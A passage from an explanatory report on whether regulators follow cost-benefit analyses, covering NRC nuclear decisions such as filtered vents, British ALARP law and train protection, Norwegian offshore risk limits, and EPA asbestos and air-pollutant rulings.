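Analysts did not calculate an uncertainty range for the estimate either. GAO's consultants believed the range would have been wide enough to make the estimate of questionable value. The staff had already called the risk highly uncertain in September, so the managers who accepted the delay had at least one warning.

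### Did the number decide it?

NRC officials gave GAO conflicting accounts of how much the risk estimate had influenced the decision. One had wanted to issue the order because the data on cracks were too limited to support a good probability estimate. Others said they had accepted the February date largely because of the estimate. Another had ignored the estimate but thought many colleagues had relied on it. The NRC added that specialists in other fields had given more weight to the strength remaining in cracked nozzles. GAO's consultants concluded that the estimate had played an important role, though probably nobody would ever know how large.

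The NRC's Inspector General reported in December 2002 that the agency had made the decision largely to reduce the cost to FirstEnergy. The NRC disputed this, and GAO found nothing in the agency's records to support or refute it. The events fit the Inspector General's account, since managers invited the company to make an offer and then accepted measures that some officials thought had no effect on safety. But the events also fit a simpler explanation, that managers thought the risk was small and saw no reason to make FirstEnergy pay for an early shutdown.

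GAO found no formal analysis of whether FirstEnergy's measures satisfied the principles that the plant had failed to meet in September. If the estimate did persuade managers to drop the order, they let a low risk estimate make up for failed engineering checks, which Regulatory Guide 1.174 does not allow.

### Filters for reactors like Fukushima's

In the dispute over filters, NRC staff wanted to add a safety measure, so the law required them to show that it was worth having. The dispute concerned 31 American boiling-water reactors with Mark I or Mark II containments. A containment is the sealed structure around a reactor, and in these designs pressure and hydrogen can build up inside it during a severe accident. Operators can release gas through a vent to stop the containment from bursting, but if the fuel has melted, the gas carries radioactive material. A filter on the vent would trap much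 of that material.

Under the backfit rule, the staff must compare the costs and benefits of a new requirement for licensed plants unless it is needed for adequate protection of the public or to bring a plant into compliance with an existing requirement. In March 2012, a year after Fukushima, the agency ordered all 31 reactors to have reliable vents. It classed the vents as necessary for adequate protection and prepared no cost-benefit analysis. But the order did not require the vents to keep working after the fuel had melted.

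In 2012 Gregory Jaczko, then the NRC's chairman, had already warned, citing experience, that the cost test could relieve owners of safety requirements. He wanted the licences of new reactors to exempt the post-Fukushima measures from the backfit rule.

In November 2012 the staff gave the commissioners a paper on what to do next, known as SECY-12-0157. Its main enclosure, NRC's *Evaluation of Options*, has four choices:

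1. Make no change beyond the vents already ordered.
2. Require vents that would work during a severe accident, at about $2 million a plant.
3. Require filters on those vents as well, at about $15 million a plant.
4. Set a standard for how much radioactive material a plant must retain, and let each owner choose how to meet it.

The staff recommended filters. To justify the cost, they had to estimate the harm a filter would prevent, including radiation doses to the public and workers and property damage on and off the site. They valued each person-rem avoided, meaning a dose of one rem to one person, at $2,000. They spread this harm over a long period because severe accidents are rare.

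When accidents are rare, a safety device has to prevent a great deal of harm in each one to pay for itself. For a rough calculation, suppose that an accident in which a filter would help happens once in 50,000 years at each reactor. The reactors had an average of 25 years left on their licences, so the chance of such an accident at a reactor in that time is about one in 2,000. Leaving aside running costs and discounting, a $15 million filter would have to prevent $30 billion of harm per accident to pay for itself, and a $2 million vent would have to prevent $4 billion. If the accidents were ten times as frequent, these amounts would fall to $3 billion and $400 million.

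The result therefore depends heavily on the frequency and consequences of severe accidents, which the staff listed among their significant uncertainties. Many of the standard values they used dated from 1997, and before Fukushima they had considered updating the guidance. They repeated the analysis with revised values to see how much the result would change.

NRC staff told the commissioners that the quantified results and eleven qualitative factors together supported filters. The factors included the value of the containment as a separate layer of protection, the danger from hydrogen, accidents that affect several reactors at once, and the use of filters in other countries.

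Risk models handle some of these factors badly, such as an earthquake that disables two neighbouring reactors, so it is reasonable to give them weight. Foreign practice is weaker evidence, because it doesn't show how much a filter would reduce risk at an American plant. The staff also had no scale for weighing the eleven factors against money, so two people could accept all of them and still disagree about whether a filter was worth $15 million a plant.

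The disagreement was also about engineering. The industry and the NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards preferred the flexible standard to mandatory filters. The staff thought the flexible standard would work but take too long, according to *NRC Staff Recommends Filters for BWR Mark I and II Vents* (2012) on the blog Michele Kearney's Nuclear Wire. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Hearing on Filtered Containment Vents* quotes the staff's argument that filters offered "the most regulatory certainty and the timeliest implementation". At an NRC briefing in January 2013, one speaker objected that a filter would be useless unless operators could also cool the molten fuel.

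The commissioners then asked NRC staff to review the industry's studies and explain why the flexible standard would address fewer accident scenarios than filters would. Lawyers for reactor owners also challenged the proposal. In *Backfitting Analysis for Filtered Vents for Mark I and II BWRs*, Stenger (2013) wrote to all five commissioners about the staff's case under the backfit rule.

### The votes of 2013 and 2015

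In March 2013 the commissioners decided against ordering filters. They told NRC staff to strengthen the existing order so that the vents would work in a severe accident, and to begin writing a rule on retaining radioactive material. Only Allison Macfarlane, who had succeeded Jaczko as chairman, supported the staff's recommendation to order filters, according to Beyond Nuclear's *NRC Commissioners Vote Down Their Staff Recommendation*. The other four commissioners were Kristine Svinicki, George Apostolakis, William Magwood and William Ostendorff. Beyond Nuclear, which campaigns against nuclear power, called the decision a loss of regulatory integrity. But the commissioners who voted against an immediate order did not necessarily oppose filters, because the planned rule could still have required them.

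The stronger vents also failed the cost test on the quantified figures. NRC staff later put their net cost at $50 million to $77 million for the Mark I reactors and $45 million to $100 million for the Mark II reactors. The commissioners still ordered them in June 2013 because of qualitative factors such as hydrogen control and layers of protection. They accepted such arguments for vents costing about $2 million a plant, but did not act on them for filters costing $15 million. Price may have been the reason, but the commissioners could also postpone a decision on filters without rejecting them, and the engineering was still in dispute.

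Power Magazine reported that the commissioners gave the staff a year to prepare the technical case for a rule and set March 2017 as the deadline for a final version. In August 2015 the commissioners told staff to stop work on it, according to the NRC text that Michele Kearney's Nuclear Wire reposted as *Hardened Vents and Filtration* (2017). The NRC never issued the rule or required filters, but the reactors kept the stronger vents.

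### How often the NRC went beyond its figures

NRC staff have searched their own files for similar cases. One table in NRC's *List of Regulatory Actions That Rely Upon the Qualitative Consideration of Factors* has 15 entries for decisions that the quantified analysis may not have justified. The commissioners rejected one of them, a letter asking owners to analyse whether a fire could make electrical circuits trigger equipment by mistake. Two others are guidance documents that reuse the figures for rules elsewhere in the table, which leaves 12 separate measures.

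| Type of measure | Measure | Net quantified cost, $ million |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Power plant security | 590–857 |
| | Weapons and background checks | 47–70 |
| | Protection of security information | 16–19 |
| | Aircraft impact assessments | 5–6 |
| Fitness of workers | Fitness-for-duty programmes | 445–694 |
| Emergencies | Emergency preparedness | 60–76 |
| Reactor safety | Vents for severe accidents | 50–77 (Mark I), 45–100 (Mark II) |
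| | Alternative standard for brittle reactor vessels | 50–57 |
| | Debris blocking emergency cooling | A net cost in some of four scenarios |
| Licensing procedure | Licences and approvals for new plants | 10–19 |
| | Environmental reviews for licence renewal | 2.3–2.6 |
| | Keeping inspection results for new plants up to date | about 2 |

Eleven of the 12 had clearly gone ahead by 2013. The exception was the rule on weapons and background checks. In October 2012, staff were still asking the commissioners for more time to finish it, according to NRC's *Commission Voting Record* (2012).

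In most of the 15 entries, staff gave the costs a money value but described the benefits only in words, so the net figure could only be negative. They valued both costs and benefits in four entries: the vents, the licensing rule for new plants, the debris problem and the fire letter. The commissioners refused the fire letter, and the analysis of the debris problem favoured action in some scenarios. The agency therefore clearly went ahead against an analysis that valued both costs and benefits in only two cases, the vents and the licensing rule, rather than in 11 or 12.

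The list also does not show how often judgement overrode the figures. NRC staff were looking for measures that relied on qualitative factors, so they did not count proposals they had dropped because the figures were poor.

### When the cost test stops a measure

The wording of the backfit rule gives officials considerable room, so a measure can pass the cost test if they judge that its unquantified benefits are large enough. The NRC classed the stronger vents as a "cost-justified" safety improvement even though the quantified costs exceeded the quantified benefits. It also put the fitness-for-duty rule and parts of the power plant security and emergency preparedness rules in this category.

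Staff write those justifications, but the commissioners make the final decision on the most expensive requirements. The commissioners accepted the staff's reasoning on security and workers' fitness, which together cost at least $1 billion. They rejected it on the fire letter and did not act on it for filters. No consistent threshold separates these decisions, so a plant owner could not have predicted them from the figures alone.

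Risks that analysts could not estimate may have been easier to regulate. The NRC imposed the power plant security rule, at a cost of up to $857 million, even though staff said they lacked the information and models to quantify fully how much it would reduce the risk to the public. Filters would have cost less, about $465 million for 31 reactors, but accident analysts had decades of experience in estimating core damage, so opponents had a specific figure to set against the staff's judgement. Nobody had a comparable estimate of how often attackers would strike a plant.

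## Do calculations settle what is "reasonably practicable" in British safety law?

NRC staff who want to add a safety measure to a licensed plant usually have to show that it is worth its cost. Under British law, by contrast, an employer must take a safety measure unless the employer can show that it is not reasonably practicable. The leading definition of that phrase reads like an instruction to do a calculation.

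### The judgment in Edwards

The definition comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 Court of Appeal case about whether it was reasonably practicable to secure the roof and sides of a mine road. Lord Justice Asquith held that the owner must make a "computation", weighing the "quantum of risk" against the money, time or trouble needed to avert it. The owner escapes liability only by showing a gross disproportion between them, with the risk insignificant beside the sacrifice. Lord Justice Tucker added that the greater the risk, the less the cost should count.

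The test favours safety in two ways. A measure can be compulsory even if it costs more than it is worth, and the employer has to prove that the cost is excessive. Uncertainty about the risk therefore counts against the employer, whereas in the American dispute over filtered vents, similar uncertainty counted against the staff who wanted the filters.

Asquith gave no figure for how large a gross disproportion is, and no court has set an authoritative one since. HSE tells its inspectors to demand more rigorous arguments where the initial risk is higher, but says that day-to-day hazards rarely need an explicit evaluation of risk. It says established good practice settles the "great majority of cases". HSE assumes that the employers, unions, suppliers and officials who agreed on that practice weighed risk against cost, but they reached agreement through discussion rather than by applying a formula.

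In the remaining cases, according to HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist*, a cost-benefit analysis alone cannot justify an intolerable risk or "evidently poor engineering", and it cannot justify departing from good practice unless the employer's alternative is at least as effective. Calculation therefore matters mainly in deciding whether an employer who already follows good practice should do more.

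### A shut-off system, worked through

Suppose a chemical plant has a one-in-10,000 chance each year of an accident that would kill ten people. A new shut-off system would remove that risk for the plant's remaining 20 years, averting 0.0001 × 10 × 20 = 0.02 deaths on average. If each death averted is valued at £2 million, the benefit is £40,000. The system costs £200,000, five times the benefit, or £10 million per death averted.

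An ordinary cost-benefit rule would reject the system. Under ALARP, the result depends on the disproportion factor, which is how many times the benefit a cost can be before it counts as grossly disproportionate. If the factor is 10, the spending limit is £400,000 and the owner must install the system. If it is 2, the limit is £80,000 and the owner can refuse.

There is no fixed algorithm for setting the factor. HSE offers only rules of thumb, which date from its submission to the 1987 inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station. They allow a factor of up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones. The calculation in the example doesn't settle whether the people at risk are workers or neighbours, or whether a risk of one in 10,000 a year is high. Somebody has to judge both, and the outcome depends on those judgements.

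The estimate of the accident's frequency matters just as much. The table shows what happens if that estimate is too high or too low by a factor of three.

| Yearly chance of the accident | Benefit | Cost divided by benefit | Factor of 10 | Factor of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 30,000 | £13,300 | 15 | Can refuse | Can refuse |
| 1 in 10,000 | £40,000 | 5 | Must install | Can refuse |
| 1 in 3,333 | £120,000 | 1.7 | Must install | Must install |

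According to HSE's checklist, inputs can be uncertain by a factor of three or more, so a ratio less than three times the disproportion factor is not a compelling reason to refuse, unless the owner has already used the most cautious values. In the middle row, the ratio of 5 is only two and a half times the factor of 2, so an inspector could reject the owner's refusal even after accepting every figure in it.

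The checklist also gives the example of an explosion at a chemical plant that would kill 20 people and injure 340, with an estimated frequency of one in 100,000 a year. Preventing it over 25 years is worth £9,283 at 2003 values, which put a death at £1,336,800. With a factor of 10, it might be reasonable to spend about £93,000 on preventing it.

That result is hard to reconcile with HSE's more general guidance, which describes spending £1 million to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people as "obviously proportionate". If the explosion in the checklist were seven and a half times as large and no more frequent, preventing it would be worth about £70,000, and a factor of 10 would justify spending about £700,000, which is still less than £1 million. The spending seems obviously proportionate only because the guidance doesn't give the explosion's probability, and people who rely on judgement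 in real cases may leave it out too. However, the calculation depends on an estimated probability of one in 100,000 a year, which no plant's own history could confirm.

### Automatic train protection

The best-known case of a calculation stopping a safety measure comes from Britain's railways. Automatic train protection monitors a train's speed throughout the journey and applies the brakes before it can pass a red signal. After a crash at Clapham Junction in London killed 35 people in 1988, Anthony Hidden's inquiry recommended the system for the national network. Faulty signal wiring had caused that crash, so the system would not have prevented it, but drivers had passed red signals in other fatal crashes. British Rail, the state railway, began trials on two routes out of London.

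In 1994 British Rail assessed the cost of fitting Automatic Train Protection across the whole network. The usually quoted figure from that assessment is about £14 million per death averted. If averting a death is valued at £2 million, the cost is seven times the benefit, so the system would count as reasonably practicable with a disproportion factor of 10 but not with a factor of 3. At HSE's 2003 value of about £1.34 million, the cost is more than ten times the benefit, and the system would not qualify with either factor. Ministers accepted that the cost was too high, and the railway gave up the plan for full fitting. Engineers turned to a cheaper device, the Train Protection and Warning System, which brakes a train that passes a red signal or approaches one too fast. It checks speed only at fixed points, so a very fast train may not stop in time.

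In September 1997 an express from Swansea passed a red signal at Southall, in west London, and hit a freight train, killing seven people. The express carried automatic train protection from one of the trials, but the system was not switched on. It would have prevented the crash if it had been working. An estimate of the deaths such equipment would avert is therefore too high if it assumes that crews always use it.

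The government made regulations in August 1999 that required train protection across the network by the start of 2004. They required full speed supervision where it was "reasonably practicable" and allowed the simpler braking system elsewhere, so the choice of technology depended partly on the ALARP test. In October 1999, before the regulations had come into force, a local train passed a red signal at Ladbroke Grove, near Paddington station, and collided with an express. The crash killed 31 people. The local train had no automatic protection, and a cost-benefit study for its operator, Thames Trains, had advised against fitting it.

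British Rail's calculation and the search for a cheaper system both came before the Southall and Ladbroke Grove crashes. The legal requirement for that system came after Southall but before Ladbroke Grove, so the Ladbroke Grove crash cannot explain the choice. It did greatly increase the pressure to finish the work quickly.

The crashes would not have transformed the calculation either. Together they killed 38 people, or a little more than one a year averaged over 30 years. The expected number of deaths would have had to rise sevenfold to bring the cost per death averted down from £14 million to £2 million.

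Once the cheaper system was in place, full protection became harder to justify. Suppose, for illustration, that the cheaper system prevented two-thirds of the deaths for a third of the money.

| Choice | Share of full cost | Share of deaths averted | Cost per death averted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full protection, starting with none | 1 | 1 | £14 million |
| Cheaper system, starting with none | 1/3 | 2/3 | £7 million |
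| Full protection, replacing the cheaper system | 1 | 1/3 | £42 million |

Only the first row uses British Rail's estimate. The third is three times as high because only the deaths that the cheaper system would not prevent now count as a benefit of full protection. This follows from HSE's instruction to its inspectors to measure every option against the present situation.

In 2001 a joint inquiry under John Uff and Lord Cullen recommended moving to full protection through a new European signalling standard, although it recognised that ordinary cost-benefit analysis would not support the expense. It gave weight to the public's expectations. Railway managers fitted the cheaper system by the deadline but did not meet the inquiry's timetable for the more expensive one.

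The calculation therefore seems to have determined which system the railways got. The Southall crash probably helped to make that system compulsory, and the Ladbroke Grove crash made it urgent. British Rail had accepted Hidden's recommendation and was already running trials, so officials might have followed it without the estimate. Few British cases record so clearly an earlier plan that officials dropped because of a calculation.

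### Using the calculation to remove protection

If a high cost can excuse an employer from adding a safety measure, the employer might also cite cost to justify removing one. Engineers call this "reverse ALARP". The employer argues that the money saved by removing or leaving out a protection is grossly disproportionate to the small increase in risk.

HSE lets employers alter their precautions when circumstances change, as long as the risk remains as low as reasonably practicable. It also accepts weaker controls if sound evidence shows that a hazard is much less dangerous than people had thought, or if an employer had voluntarily gone beyond good practice. But saving money does not by itself justify weaker controls. Where several options pass the cost test, the employer must choose the one that leaves the least risk, and HSE says the law prevents HSE from accepting a "less protected but significantly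 cheaper option".

The arithmetic often supports this position, because money already spent no longer counts as a cost of keeping the measure. Suppose the shut-off system costs £150,000 to buy and install and £50,000 to maintain for 20 years. Before the purchase, the total cost is five times the £40,000 benefit, so an owner with a factor of 2 can refuse. After the purchase, keeping the system costs £50,000, or 1.25 times the benefit, so the owner must keep it. Two identical plants could lawfully differ for decades because one had already bought the system.

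In the United States, by contrast, Regulatory Guide 1.174 lets a nuclear plant owner drop a test if the added risk is small enough, without showing that the test costs far more than it is worth. The British approach makes it harder to remove small safety measures one at a time, although it may also preserve some that achieve very little.

HSE's approach works less well for protection that a designer leaves out, since there is no existing measure to compare with. For new installations, HSE tells its staff to start from an option known to be reasonably practicable, such as current good practice. If the technology is too new for good practice to exist, designers have more freedom to choose a starting point that suits them.

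### Norway's argument about fixed limits

An alternative to Britain's flexible test is to set a maximum risk in advance and require everyone to stay below it. Norway's offshore oil industry did this for more than 20 years. Companies chose their own limits, known as risk acceptance criteria, and analysed each installation to see whether it met them. Many people in the industry thought a risk analysis would be meaningless without such limits.

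Terje Aven and Jan Erik Vinnem, two Norwegian risk researchers, disputed this in *On the use of risk acceptance criteria in the offshore oil and gas industry* (2005). They proposed a system with no fixed limits, in which companies would look for the most cost-effective ways to reduce risk, judging cost-effectiveness broadly. Their system was similar to Britain's ALARP approach but not identical.

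An invented platform illustrates their concern. The company's limit for the chance of losing the main escape route is one in 10,000 a year, and analysts estimate 0.8 in 10,000. The platform passes, so nobody has a reason to ask whether a cheap fire wall would halve the risk. If the estimate had been 1.2 in 10,000, the company could have built the wall, but revising an assumption about how often gas leaks ignite might have been cheaper. In both cases the limit leads the analysts to focus on showing compliance. Charles Haddon-Cave made a related criticism of the paperwork for the RAF's Nimrod aircraft after one caught fire and crashed in 2006.

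Limits also protect individuals whom a cost comparison might leave in great danger because protecting them is expensive, and an inspector can easily check whether a limit is met. Britain keeps an upper limit for the first reason, and no cost-benefit analysis can justify a risk in the intolerable region above it. Eirik Abrahamsen and Aven later argued that governments should set any limits, because an oil company does not bear all the losses from an accident and will tend to choose a limit that is too lax.

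The Norwegian debate is mostly about incentives, not about how many decisions came out differently under each system. Aven and Vinnem's case against risk limits depends on what companies do after meeting them. Under ALARP, companies have a legal duty to keep reducing risk, but the duty is effective only if inspectors are willing to press them.

### Britain's nuclear review

British nuclear regulation combines the two approaches, and the *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* concluded that it had made the sector far too cautious. The economist John Fingleton led the UK government taskforce that produced the review. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) has nine numerical targets, each with an upper and a lower value. Above the upper value, the Basic Safety Level, an operator must usually make improvements even at very high cost. Below the lower value, the Basic Safety Objective, inspectors stop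 pressing for more, but the operator must still do anything else that is reasonably practicable.

ONR derives the lower value for radiation doses to the public by assuming that a one-in-a-million yearly risk of death is "broadly acceptable" and that each sievert of radiation adds a 5 per cent chance of fatal cancer. Dividing the risk by the chance of cancer per sievert gives 0.00002 sieverts, or 0.02 millisieverts, a year. The average person in Britain receives about 2.7 millisieverts a year, mostly from natural sources and medical procedures.

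Fingleton's taskforce found that operators and inspectors treated these lower values as goals to reach, although ONR describes them as guides for inspectors. It also found that a 2006 update had lowered the dose targets because average doses in the industry had fallen, not because estimates of the harm had changed much. According to the taskforce, the figures encouraged companies to keep spending, whereas the Norwegian argument is that fixed figures encourage companies to stop too early.

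The taskforce found that operators routinely use probabilistic assessments to estimate how much a measure would reduce risk, but rarely put a money value on the benefit to compare with the cost. A large majority of their ALARP assessments are qualitative. The taskforce thought this left operators unable to resist expensive demands, and wanted them to use cost-benefit analysis more widely.

One of its examples shows what a calculation could have added. The designers of a proposed reactor included expensive air filters that reduced releases by one ten-thousandth of the legal dose limit. If that limit is the public one of 1 millisievert a year, the filters would cut a person's yearly risk of fatal cancer by about one in 200 million. At £2 million per death averted, that is worth a penny a year for each person exposed, or ten pence with a disproportion factor of 10. The filters would have needed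 to protect a very large population for a very long time to justify much expense.

However, the taskforce chose such examples to support its case and did not count how often operators overspent. It also reported that the Atomic Weapons Establishment, which makes Britain's nuclear warheads, saved about £94 million by arguing successfully for less demanding earthquake protection in a new building. That suggests the existing law already allowed operators to contest safety requirements.

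The taskforce wanted to change the law anyway. It noted that people apply a disproportion factor of 10 at the upper value and 1 at the lower one, and that the courts have been inconsistent about whether the disproportion must be gross. In 2011 Lord Mance, a Supreme Court judge, called the gross disproportion test "an unjustified gloss" on the wording of the statute, but lawyers disagree about whether his remark is binding. The taskforce recommended asking instead whether a measure is proportionate, considering the hazard, its likelihood and scale, the cost, official guidance, and whether the measure might prevent a desirable activity. The lawyer Nail (2025) pointed out in *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk* that this change would affect health and safety law well beyond the nuclear industry.

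The change could matter more than any improvement in the estimates. If "proportionate" came to mean that costs should roughly equal benefits, the owner in the chemical plant example would have to spend at most £40,000 instead of £400,000, with no change in the estimated risk. The taskforce did not propose a factor, so courts and regulators would have had to work out how far the new test lowered the limit on spending.

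Ministers accepted all 47 recommendations in principle, but their detailed plan is more cautious here. In *Building our nuclear nation* (March 2026), they promised to define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation for nuclear employers, rather than replace it, and to maintain the protection of workers and the public. They also kept the legal dose limits and the assumption that cancer risk rises in proportion to dose. The passage that promises to make the law clearer reverses the existing test, probably through a drafting error, by describing a measure as necessary unless its *benefit* is grossly disproportionate to its cost.

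An expert panel was due to define tolerable and broadly acceptable risk for the nuclear sector by June 2026. Ministers planned to consult on the legal definition by the summer and finish by the end of the year. At the end of September, Wangmo (2026) reported in *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* that the Centre for British Progress, a think tank, had found significant progress on only ten of the 47 recommendations. The risk definitions were more than 90 days late.

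ONR consulted on revised safety principles from 27 July to 18 September, with a final version due in December, according to nuclear-news' *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles* (2026). When the consultation closed, the government's definitions, which the new principles are meant to reflect, were still overdue. In a policy published at the end of September, ONR also reminded inspectors that good practice is a regulatory concept that the law does not prescribe.

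Andy Stirling and Phil Johnstone, policy researchers at the University of Sussex, argue that the reforms rest on assumption rather than evidence and play down the safety risks. Their critique, which nuclear-news' *UK Civil-Military Nuclear Policy* (2026) reposted in October, also says the plans remain the basis of nuclear policy under the new prime minister, Andy Burnham. The disputed factor between cost and benefit now depends on how his government words a definition, which no risk assessment can supply.

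## Do regulators follow the results of their cost-benefit analyses?

No British court has fixed how far the cost of a safety measure may exceed its benefit before an employer can refuse it. American agencies have no fixed multiple either, but economists have inferred the limit that officials seem to have applied from their past decisions. The strongest study of this kind concerns the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which regulates pollution and toxic products. Van Houtven and Cropper (1996), in *When is a Life Too Costly to Save*, gathered the agency's own estimates for 39 uses of asbestos, 245 uses of cancer-causing pesticides on food crops, and 40 sources of toxic air pollution.

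They asked whether the agency was less likely to regulate when the cost was high, and more likely when regulation would avoid more cases of cancer. Broadly, it was, for asbestos, pesticides and toxic air pollutants. The result for air pollutants is surprising, because under the Clean Air Act of 1970 officials were supposed to ignore cost when they limited them. For asbestos and pesticides, they had to weigh costs against benefits.

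### The price of an asbestos ban

In 1985 the EPA announced that it intended to ban all 39 uses of asbestos. For each product, its analysts then tried to estimate how many cancer cases a ban would avoid and how much it would cost producers and consumers. They produced both figures for 31 products. The agency eventually banned 27 of the 39 uses.

In Van Houtven and Cropper's model, the agency bans a product if aM + bC is greater than zero, where M is the number of cancer cases avoided and C is the cost in millions of dollars. Officials give a weight of a to avoiding one case and a weight of b, which is negative, to each million dollars of cost. They also respond to things the formula omits, such as politics, so the economists added a random term and estimated the probability of a ban. The economists found that a was 4.85 and b was −0.099. The two terms cancel out when the cost per case avoided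 is 4.85/0.099, which implies a limit of about $49 million in 1989 dollars.

The model predicted 87 per cent of the decisions correctly, or 27 of the 31 with full figures. Simply banning every product that cost less than $49 million per case would have matched the same number. Some of the products were:

| Product | Cancer cases avoided | Cost, $ million | Cost per case, $ million | Decision | Fits a $49 million limit? |
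|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement drum brake linings | 136 | 13.9 | 0.1 | Banned | Yes |
| Asbestos-cement pipe | 4.0 | 178.5 | 45 | Banned | Yes |
| Asbestos-cement shingles | 0.41 | 31.7 | 77 | Banned | No |
| Automatic transmission parts | 0.0004 | 0.2 | 500 | Banned | No |
| Packing | 0.011 | 0.5 | 43 | Spared | No |
| Reinforced plastics | 0.66 | 40.6 | 62 | Spared | Yes |
| Missile liner | 0.32 | 1,002 | 3,169 | Spared | Yes |

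The fourth misfit is a type of gasket that the agency did not ban at $48 million per case, just below the limit. The ban on transmission parts cost $500 million per case but only $200,000 in total, so officials had little reason to make an exception. Only the shingles are a serious departure. The 87 per cent accuracy is less impressive than it sounds, because the agency banned 21 of these 31 products, and guessing "banned" every time would have been right 68 per cent of the time.

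The limit was far above what economists would have recommended. Studies of the extra pay that workers accept for dangerous jobs put the value of a statistical life at about $5 million at the time. With a $5 million limit, the EPA would have banned 12 of the 31 products instead of 21. Those 12 bans accounted for 92 per cent of the cancer cases avoided by the 21, at 8 per cent of the cost. The other nine cost $488 million and avoided about 16 cases. Officials therefore followed the ranking in the analysis but banned more products than an ordinary cost-benefit test would have supported. In British terms, they behaved as if the disproportion factor were about 10.

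The true limit may have been even higher, because analysts discounted future costs but not future cancers and assumed that whatever replaced asbestos would be harmless. About half the cancer cases would have occurred between 2025 and 2054, and another 30 per cent after that. If every case were ten years away, a 3 per cent discount rate would raise the limit to $65 million. The ban went well beyond an ordinary cost-benefit test, and a federal appeals court later overturned it, partly because the EPA had ignored the timing of the cancers and the dangers of substitutes. The judges also thought the agency had given too little weight to cost.

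### When a court told the EPA to ignore cost

For each source of an air pollutant, officials chose among several levels of control, including none. Van Houtven and Cropper used these choices to estimate how much weight officials gave to cancer cases and to cost. Before 1987, officials behaved as if avoiding a cancer case were worth about $16 million, so they were weighing costs even though the law did not allow it.

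The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued, and in 1987 a federal appeals court ruled that the EPA had to reduce the risk to an acceptable level before considering cost. The implied value of avoiding a cancer case then rose to $194 million. The economists' model fit better when they separated sources by the lifetime cancer risk of the most exposed person, usually somebody living nearby. If that risk was below one in 10,000, the agency still acted as though avoiding a case were worth about $15 million. If it was higher, cost no longer had a statistically clear effect on the agency's decisions.

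Four of the decisions show the pattern:

| Source and year | Lifetime risk to the most exposed person, per 10,000 | Cost per case avoided, $ million | Did the EPA require the control? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glass plants, 1986 | 9 | 12 | Yes |
| Secondary lead plants, 1986 | 4 | 70 | No |
| Benzene waste operations, 1990 | 20 | 179 | Yes |
| Surface uranium mines, 1989 | 0.5 | 36 | No |

Not every decision fits this pattern. In 1989 the agency declined to require a control at Department of Energy sites, although it would have cost only about $7 million per case prevented and the most exposed person faced a risk of two in 10,000.

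Comparing decisions before and after the 1987 ruling is the closest that the statistical studies come to an experiment. If cost had not influenced officials before the ruling, an instruction to ignore it would have changed nothing. Van Houtven and Cropper also tested whether the shift began a few years earlier and found that it did not. However, all the decisions after the ruling in their data date from 1989 and 1990, when a new president was in office, so some of the change could reflect the new administration's priorities. Cost kept its old weight for risks below one in 10,000, which suggests that the ruling caused the shift, because a general change in attitudes would have affected those decisions too.

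The ruling shows that cost mattered to officials. It does not show that they needed a formal analysis to tell them about it.

### What a close fit cannot prove

In the pesticide decisions, officials used some numbers in the analysis and disregarded others. The model predicted 86 per cent of the decisions, and implied that officials valued avoiding a cancer case among the workers who apply pesticides at about $52 million, though with a wide margin of error. For consumers who ate the residues, the implied value was never more than $100,000. The EPA's figures for dietary risk were often enormous. It estimated that benomyl, a fungicide, caused 200 cancer cases a year through macadamia nuts and another 200 through almonds. But that estimate assumed that the nuts carried the maximum residue allowed by law, when most of the residue disappears before anyone eats them. Van Houtven and Cropper suggest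 that officials discounted figures they knew to be inflated.

The close fit for asbestos has other possible explanations. The economists used the EPA's official estimates because they wanted to know what information officials had, and staff who already favoured a ban could have chosen assumptions that supported it. Some products are also so dangerous and easy to replace that officials would ban them without a calculation, which was probably true of brake linings. Cost could also have influenced the decision through lobbying. A ban on asbestos diaphragms would have cost $2.3 billion, and the companies that would have paid had good reason to complain, whatever the analysts wrote.

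The agency's original plan is better evidence that the analysis influenced its decisions than the fit between the final rule and the estimates. Officials said in 1985 that they meant to ban every product, but the final rule spared 12. Of the ten spared products with full figures, eight would have cost more than $49 million per case to ban. Whatever changed the officials' minds was closely related to the estimated costs and benefits. The analysis and the companies' objections are both plausible explanations.

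### Rejected rules were barely worse than accepted ones

These results seem to contradict Farrow's finding that rejected rules were only slightly worse value than accepted ones. In *Improving Regulatory Performance* (2000), he links White House review to the rejection of some inefficient regulations but reports no improvement in the cost-effectiveness of those that agencies issued.

Van Houtven and Cropper looked at how one agency chose among similar products or sources, and Farrow looked at whether reviewers outside the agency improved its choices. Both findings can be right, because an agency that already avoids the most expensive options in its own field leaves less for a reviewer to reject.

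The reviewer might be expected to matter more in comparisons between fields, since no single agency has reason to compare childproof lighters with landfill. Hahn and Tetlock plot 79 final regulations by cost per statistical life saved, mostly from data compiled by John Morrall, a former White House economist. A 1993 rule on childproof lighters cost about $100,000 per life. A 1991 rule on solid waste disposal cost more than $100 billion per life, over a million times as much. Moving even a little money from the second kind of rule to the first would have saved more lives at no extra cost. The spread was wider in the 19 years after 1986 than in the 19 years before, even though President Reagan had required cost-benefit analysis in 1981. But these are averages for whole rules, and some of the estimates are very uncertain.

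Rules often pass a cost-benefit test, but this doesn't show whether the analysis influenced them. Hahn and Tetlock examined the 95 major rules from 1995 to 2005 for which agencies had put a money value on substantial costs and benefits. They found that 14 would probably fail, with costs exceeding benefits by a combined $2.8 billion a year. The other 81 may have passed because analysis weeded out or improved bad proposals, or because most of the proposals were good to begin with. The sample also excludes rules whose benefits were not given a money value.

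Richard Williams, an economist at a federal agency for more than 25 years, thought Hahn and Tetlock's doubts about the overall influence of analysis were premature. Outsiders cannot observe the meetings in which officials drop or modify an option, so he interviewed senior economists at health, safety, environmental and security agencies. In *The Influence of Regulatory Economists in Federal Health and Safety Agencies* (Williams 2008), these economists rated the influence of economic analysis on their agencies' rules at about 5 out of 10 on average, and thought it should be about 7.5.

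The range, from 2 to 10, matters more than the average. If analysis is influential at a few agencies and nearly irrelevant at others, a study that pools them could easily find no clear effect. The interviews do not prove this, because economists may overestimate their own importance and Williams did not choose them at random. But some of them were frank about how limited the influence of analysis was. One complained that decision-makers never explained what they wanted, and wished to know "whether or not there is anything that will change their mind".

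### Why an analysis often could not decide the matter

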